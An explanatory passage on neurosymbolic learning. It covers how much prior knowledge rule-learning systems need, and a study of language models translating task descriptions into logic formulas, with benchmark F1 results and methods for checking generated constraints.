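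A few labels can make a large difference. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) tested a system on 4-by-4 Sudoku boards made of photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. The system knew the rules but had to learn the four classes. When every training board came with the correct class of one cell, all eight runs learned the classes. When only 20% of the boards came with this label, two runs succeeded. The other six satisfied every constraint on the training boards but identified only 5% to 54% of the photographs correctly. If the system had also had to learn the rules, it could have gone wrong in even more ways.

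The successful systems for visual Sudoku also had such labels, since the digits in the empty cells show what the symbols mean. In tic-tac-toe, the same image network read all nine squares, and the template limited the form of the rule, which probably ruled out many bad solutions.

### What people still have to supply

Each of these methods replaces a finished rule with some weaker form of knowledge.

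| Method | Vocabulary it starts with | Limits on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint acquisition | all variables | a list or language of possible constraints |
| ∂ILP | objects, relations and background facts | clause templates |
| SATNet | all variables | a maximum number of clauses |
| Defresne and colleagues' system | cells, coordinates and possible values | only pairs of cells |
| Logic of Hypotheses | input features and a number of concept outputs | candidate rules or a layered template |

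*A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) found that systems using answer set programming, a more expressive kind of logic program, also rely on handwritten background knowledge, and that developers have to heavily restrict the search for rules. A few systems, such as MetaAbd, learn a logic program and an image network together, but they also start with part of the knowledge.

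Faster computers would allow longer lists and looser templates, but every method still needs some limit or preference. Five true-or-false variables have 32 combinations, and a rule allows or forbids each one, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, distinct rules. If the data show which of 20 combinations are valid and which are not, the other 12 remain open, and 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit the data perfectly. Choosing among them requires an assumption from outside the data, such as a preference for short rules or a list of candidates.

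Supplying candidate rules is easier than supplying the correct rule, because an expert can include several versions and the system can use the data to choose among them. But the correct rule has to be one of the candidates. In the wildfire task, the system could not learn that power lines start fires if power lines were missing from both the features and the candidates.

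## Writing the rules with language models

A system that learns rules from data can find only the rules that its candidates or templates allow, but a language model can write a rule that nobody has listed, as long as someone describes it in words. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by having language models translate descriptions into logic, then training networks with the resulting formulas.

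### From a description to a circuit

People write the two inputs, which are a description of the rule and a list of the variables with their names and meanings. Suppose variable 1 is "the light is green", variable 2 is "the road is clear" and variable 3 is "the car moves forward". The rule (green ∧ clear) → forward is the clause ¬green ∨ ¬clear ∨ forward. In DIMACS, a text format that logic solvers accept, this clause is "-1 -2 3 0", where a minus sign means "not" and 0 ends the clause.

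The language model can write DIMACS directly, write clauses using variable names and the words AND, OR and NOT, or write a short Python program that generates the clauses. A program helps when a simple rule needs many clauses. For example, the rule that exactly one of 100 classes applies needs 4,951 clauses (one requiring at least one class and 4,950 that each rule out a pair of classes applying together), which a few lines of Python can generate.

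Ordinary software then converts the output to clauses. If it finds a syntax error, it sends the formula and the error message back to the language model, up to five times. This loop cannot detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. The last step compiles the clauses into a circuit for either a semantic probabilistic layer (SPL), which enforces the rule as a hard constraint, or the semantic loss, which treats it as a soft constraint.

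### Scoring a formula by what it allows

Some earlier benchmarks test generated constraints less strictly. One test checks whether the generated formula and the correct one are both satisfiable, and another checks whether a solution found with the generated formula satisfies the correct one. A model that wrote animal → cat instead of cat → animal would pass the first test, and it would pass the second if the solver happened to return "cat and animal".

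Bortolotti and colleagues instead count the assignments that each formula allows and those that both allow. These counts give the generated formula's precision and recall, as described earlier, and the score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For animal → cat, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The researchers counted exactly for up to 20 variables and used an approximate counter for larger formulas.

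One task encodes two digits and their sum in binary. There are 100 valid assignments, one for each pair of digits. But four bits can also represent 10 to 15, so a formula that omits the upper limit of 9 allows 16 × 16 = 256 assignments. It allows every valid assignment, but its precision is only 0.39 and its F1 is 0.56. With only a short description, the small model qwen3-8b wrote a formula that allowed exactly 2.56 times as many assignments as the correct one, so it apparently made this mistake.

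### Scores on three benchmarks

The researchers' own benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, has 18 tasks with 9 to 102 variables. The tasks include the ROAD-R rules, sushi rankings, digit addition and 4-by-4 Sudoku. The researchers also used 1,041 logic puzzles from an existing collection, satbench, and 85 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling, adapted from *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025). They call this last set dcpbench.

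Each model used five output formats, each with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table gives each model's F1 averaged over these ten settings and its F1 in its best setting. For auto-nesy-bench, the table includes only results for the more detailed of two descriptions of each task.

| Model | auto-nesy-bench: average | Best | satbench: average | Best | dcpbench: average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
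| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.324 | 0.433 |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.992 | not tested | not tested |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 0.935 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| qwen3-coder-next | 0.478 | 0.755 | 0.648 | 0.859 | 0.139 | 0.302 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 0.649 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Results from the best setting are closer to what users would experience, since they can avoid formats that work badly. These results are slightly too high, because the researchers chose the setting using the same tasks they tested it on.

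The puzzles in satbench are easy to translate because their descriptions closely follow the clauses. For example, "Either Ben does not sign up, or Ana does not sign up" states a single clause. The dcpbench problems average 394,204 clauses, compared with 7,966 in auto-nesy-bench. On all three benchmarks, larger formulas tended to get lower scores.

The output format had a large effect on F1. On auto-nesy-bench, programs that used the Python library CPMpy averaged 0.575, compared with 0.364 for formulas written directly in DIMACS, even though DIMACS caused the fewest syntax errors. In one setting, qwen3-coder-next wrote DIMACS without syntax errors for all 85 dcpbench problems, but its F1 was 0.005.

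Other researchers also have language models write in high-level languages. *Text2Model* (2026) hypothesises that MiniZinc, a language for describing constraint problems, suits language models. In MiniZinc, a single all_different statement can replace a separate inequality for every pair of variables. *Gala* (2025) organises a system of language-model agents around ready-made constraints of this kind. The advantage of CPMpy over DIMACS fits *Text2Model*'s hypothesis, though on satbench gpt-oss-120b did about equally well in every format.

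Bortolotti and colleagues tested only open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, dates from 2025. The scores therefore probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, especially on dcpbench, which has the most room for improvement.

### How much the description has to contain

Each task in auto-nesy-bench has a detailed description and a short one. For digit addition, the short version gives only the rule that the sum equals the first digit plus the second. The detailed version adds that each digit and the sum must have exactly one value. Across all models and formats, detailed descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.330 to 0.455.

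The difference was larger in the next experiment, where the researchers trained SPL networks with formulas from three of the models. They used CPMpy and step-by-step reasoning throughout. The last column compares the networks' F1 with that of networks trained on the expert's formula, averaged over the tasks with a usable formula.

| Model | Description | Usable formulas, of 18 | Equivalent to the expert's | Average change in F1 |
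|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | detailed | 18 | 16 | −0.03 |
| olmo3-32b-think | detailed | 12 | 11 | −0.02 |
| qwen3-8b | detailed | 11 | 10 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | short | 16 | 9 | −0.12 |
| olmo3-32b-think | short | 12 | 7 | −0.15 |
| qwen3-8b | short | 12 | 6 | −0.14 |

With detailed descriptions, the two smaller models failed on 6 and 7 tasks. Only five of these 13 failures came from wrong formulas, including three formulas that no assignment could satisfy. In four other cases the model produced no formula, and in the remaining four it produced one that the software could not compile or train with.

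Short descriptions led to more wrong formulas. In the driving task, the short version allows the car to move forward if "it is allowed to proceed and the road ahead is clear". All three models left out five or six of the 25 variables. For example, gpt-oss-120b left out "follow", which means there is a vehicle ahead that the car can follow. The variable list explains "follow", but only the detailed description makes it a reason to move forward.

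### Which mistakes matter

The earlier comparison of wrong formulas showed that permissive rules do less harm than strict ones. However, the number of assignments a formula allows is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. The table shows six wrong formulas that the models wrote from short descriptions. A ratio of 2 means the formula allows twice as many assignments as the correct one.

| Task | Model | Kind of formula | Ratio | Change in the network's F1 |
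|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes | qwen3-8b | permissive | 19.62 | −0.06 |
| Binary digit addition | qwen3-8b | permissive | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Binary digit addition | olmo3-32b-think | incomparable | 2.56 | −0.43 |
| Chest X-rays | olmo3-32b-think | incomparable | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Chest X-rays | gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| Pairs of coloured shapes | gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0.02 | −0.36 |

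The formula with a ratio of 19.62 seems to have done no extra harm, because equivalent formulas lost just as much on that task. In the X-ray task, four possible findings determine a severity code, so there are 16 valid assignments. The ratio of 0.94 means gpt-oss-120b's formula forbade one of them. The large drop suggests it was a common one, such as a healthy patient with no findings. The other X-ray formula allowed the right number of assignments but the wrong ones, and the network's F1 fell to zero.

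All these networks finished training even though the strict formulas ruled out correct labels, so developers can't rely on an infinite loss to detect these errors.

Sometimes the ratio also shows what went wrong. On the Warcraft task, gpt-oss-120b and olmo3-32b-think both wrote permissive formulas with a ratio of 1.75, even when given the detailed description. The task is to select edges that form one of the 184 paths between opposite corners of a 4-by-4 grid. A formula that checks only how many selected edges meet at each square also allows a path together with a separate closed loop, which adds 138 combinations and gives a ratio of 322 / 184 = 1.75. Both models therefore almost certainly failed to exclude loops, although the description explicitly forbids them. The mistake did little harm because no training label contained a loop.

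### Equivalent formulas with different results

Some networks scored lower with a generated formula than with the expert's even when both allowed exactly the same assignments, so the content of the formulas cannot explain the drop. With detailed descriptions, the drop was up to 0.09, on one of the shape tasks and on a task with 100 image classes. With short descriptions, it was between 0.23 and 0.49 on Sudoku.

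The circuits may explain the losses. In SPL, the network outputs the circuit's parameters, and two equivalent formulas can compile into circuits with different shapes and numbers of parameters. The researchers therefore tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each formula. They did not test whether the circuits or the tuning caused the losses.

Their results with the semantic loss support this explanation. With this loss, the network has one output per variable regardless of the circuit, and equivalent formulas define the same loss. On the two tasks where SPL lost up to 0.09, networks trained with the generated formulas came within 0.01 of those trained with the expert's. On Sudoku, the formulas from short descriptions gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.89, against 0.85 for the expert's.

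This also makes small losses from wrong formulas hard to interpret. On ROAD-R, gpt-oss-120b's formula had a ratio of 1.03 with the detailed description and 76.64 with the short one, but F1 fell by 0.09 in both cases, so the formula's mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The mistakes did affect consistency, since 12% of the predictions broke the correct rules with the short description.

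### Generated formulas as soft constraints

With correct formulas, the semantic loss mostly improved consistency and left F1 almost unchanged. On the sushi rankings, only 6% of an ordinary network's predictions were valid. The expert's formula raised this to 88%, and the generated formulas to 95–97%.

A wrong formula usually does less damage in the loss than in a layer. The X-ray formula that reduced SPL's F1 to zero lowered F1 only from 0.57 to 0.48 when the researchers used the formula as a penalty. But the share of predictions that obeyed the correct rule fell from 91% to 2%. The penalty had a weight of 1, which can make a wrong rule count as much as the labels, as in the penguin example. A smaller weight would probably have done less harm.

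### What people still write

Because people supplied the variables, the language models did not have to decide what the rules should be about. *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (2026) has language models do more. Under a person's supervision, they turn a task description into a complete program, including the concepts and the relations between them. Users needed 10 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour to write just one component by hand.

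The description also has to be correct, and writing a good one can take as much work as writing the formula. The detailed description of ROAD-R lists dozens of forbidden pairs, such as "bus stop and parking area", and writing each pair is almost the same as writing its clause. Language models save more work when a few sentences can describe many clauses, as with the 400 clauses for Sudoku, or when the person writing the rules knows the subject but not logic.

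Two of the researchers wrote each description independently and then compared their versions clause by clause. Even so, the ROAD-R description seems to contain a mistake. One line requires anything that pushes an object to be a pedestrian, and a later line forbids "pedestrian and pushing an object", so together they forbid pushing an object at all. This may be one reason why gpt-oss-120b's formula for ROAD-R forbade some valid assignments, since a language model that follows a mistaken description will write the wrong rule.

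### Checking a generated formula

A user who needs a language model to write the rule has no correct formula to check the result against, as a benchmark does, and the result can look convincing even when it is wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that people can inspect and correct generated formulas. This is realistic for a short program, but not for the clauses the program outputs, which number 129,648 in one of their tasks.

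Labelled examples are a good way to find formulas that are too strict. Every correct label should satisfy the formula, and a computer can check this for a whole dataset before training starts. If ROAD-R contains a pedestrian pushing a pram, that one box would reveal the mistake about pushing.

Testing a formula on correct labels won't show that it is too permissive, because a formula that is too permissive still allows all of them. A person can look for invalid assignments in a random sample of those the formula allows. In the Warcraft task, 138 of the 322 allowed assignments are invalid because they contain a loop, so five random samples have a 94% chance of including at least one. If only 3% of the allowed assignments were invalid, it would take about 100 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

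Counting the assignments a formula allows is sometimes enough to show that it is wrong. For example, there are 100 pairs of digits, so a formula for digit addition should allow 100 assignments, not 256.

Two language models can also each write a formula, and a solver can then find an assignment on which the formulas disagree. A person only has to decide whether that assignment is valid, as in constraint acquisition. But agreement between models is weak evidence that a formula is correct. Both models that wrote a usable Warcraft formula allowed loops, and both larger models, when given the short description of the coloured shapes, wrote formulas that kept only 2% of the valid assignments.

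*CP-SynC* (2026) automates part of this work by using language-model agents to write MiniZinc models and generated checkers to test them. A checker can catch translation mistakes, but if it comes from the same description as the formula, it may repeat any mistake in that description. Bortolotti and colleagues used their system's correction loop only for syntax errors, but it could also tell the language model when a check fails, such as when the formula forbids a correct label.
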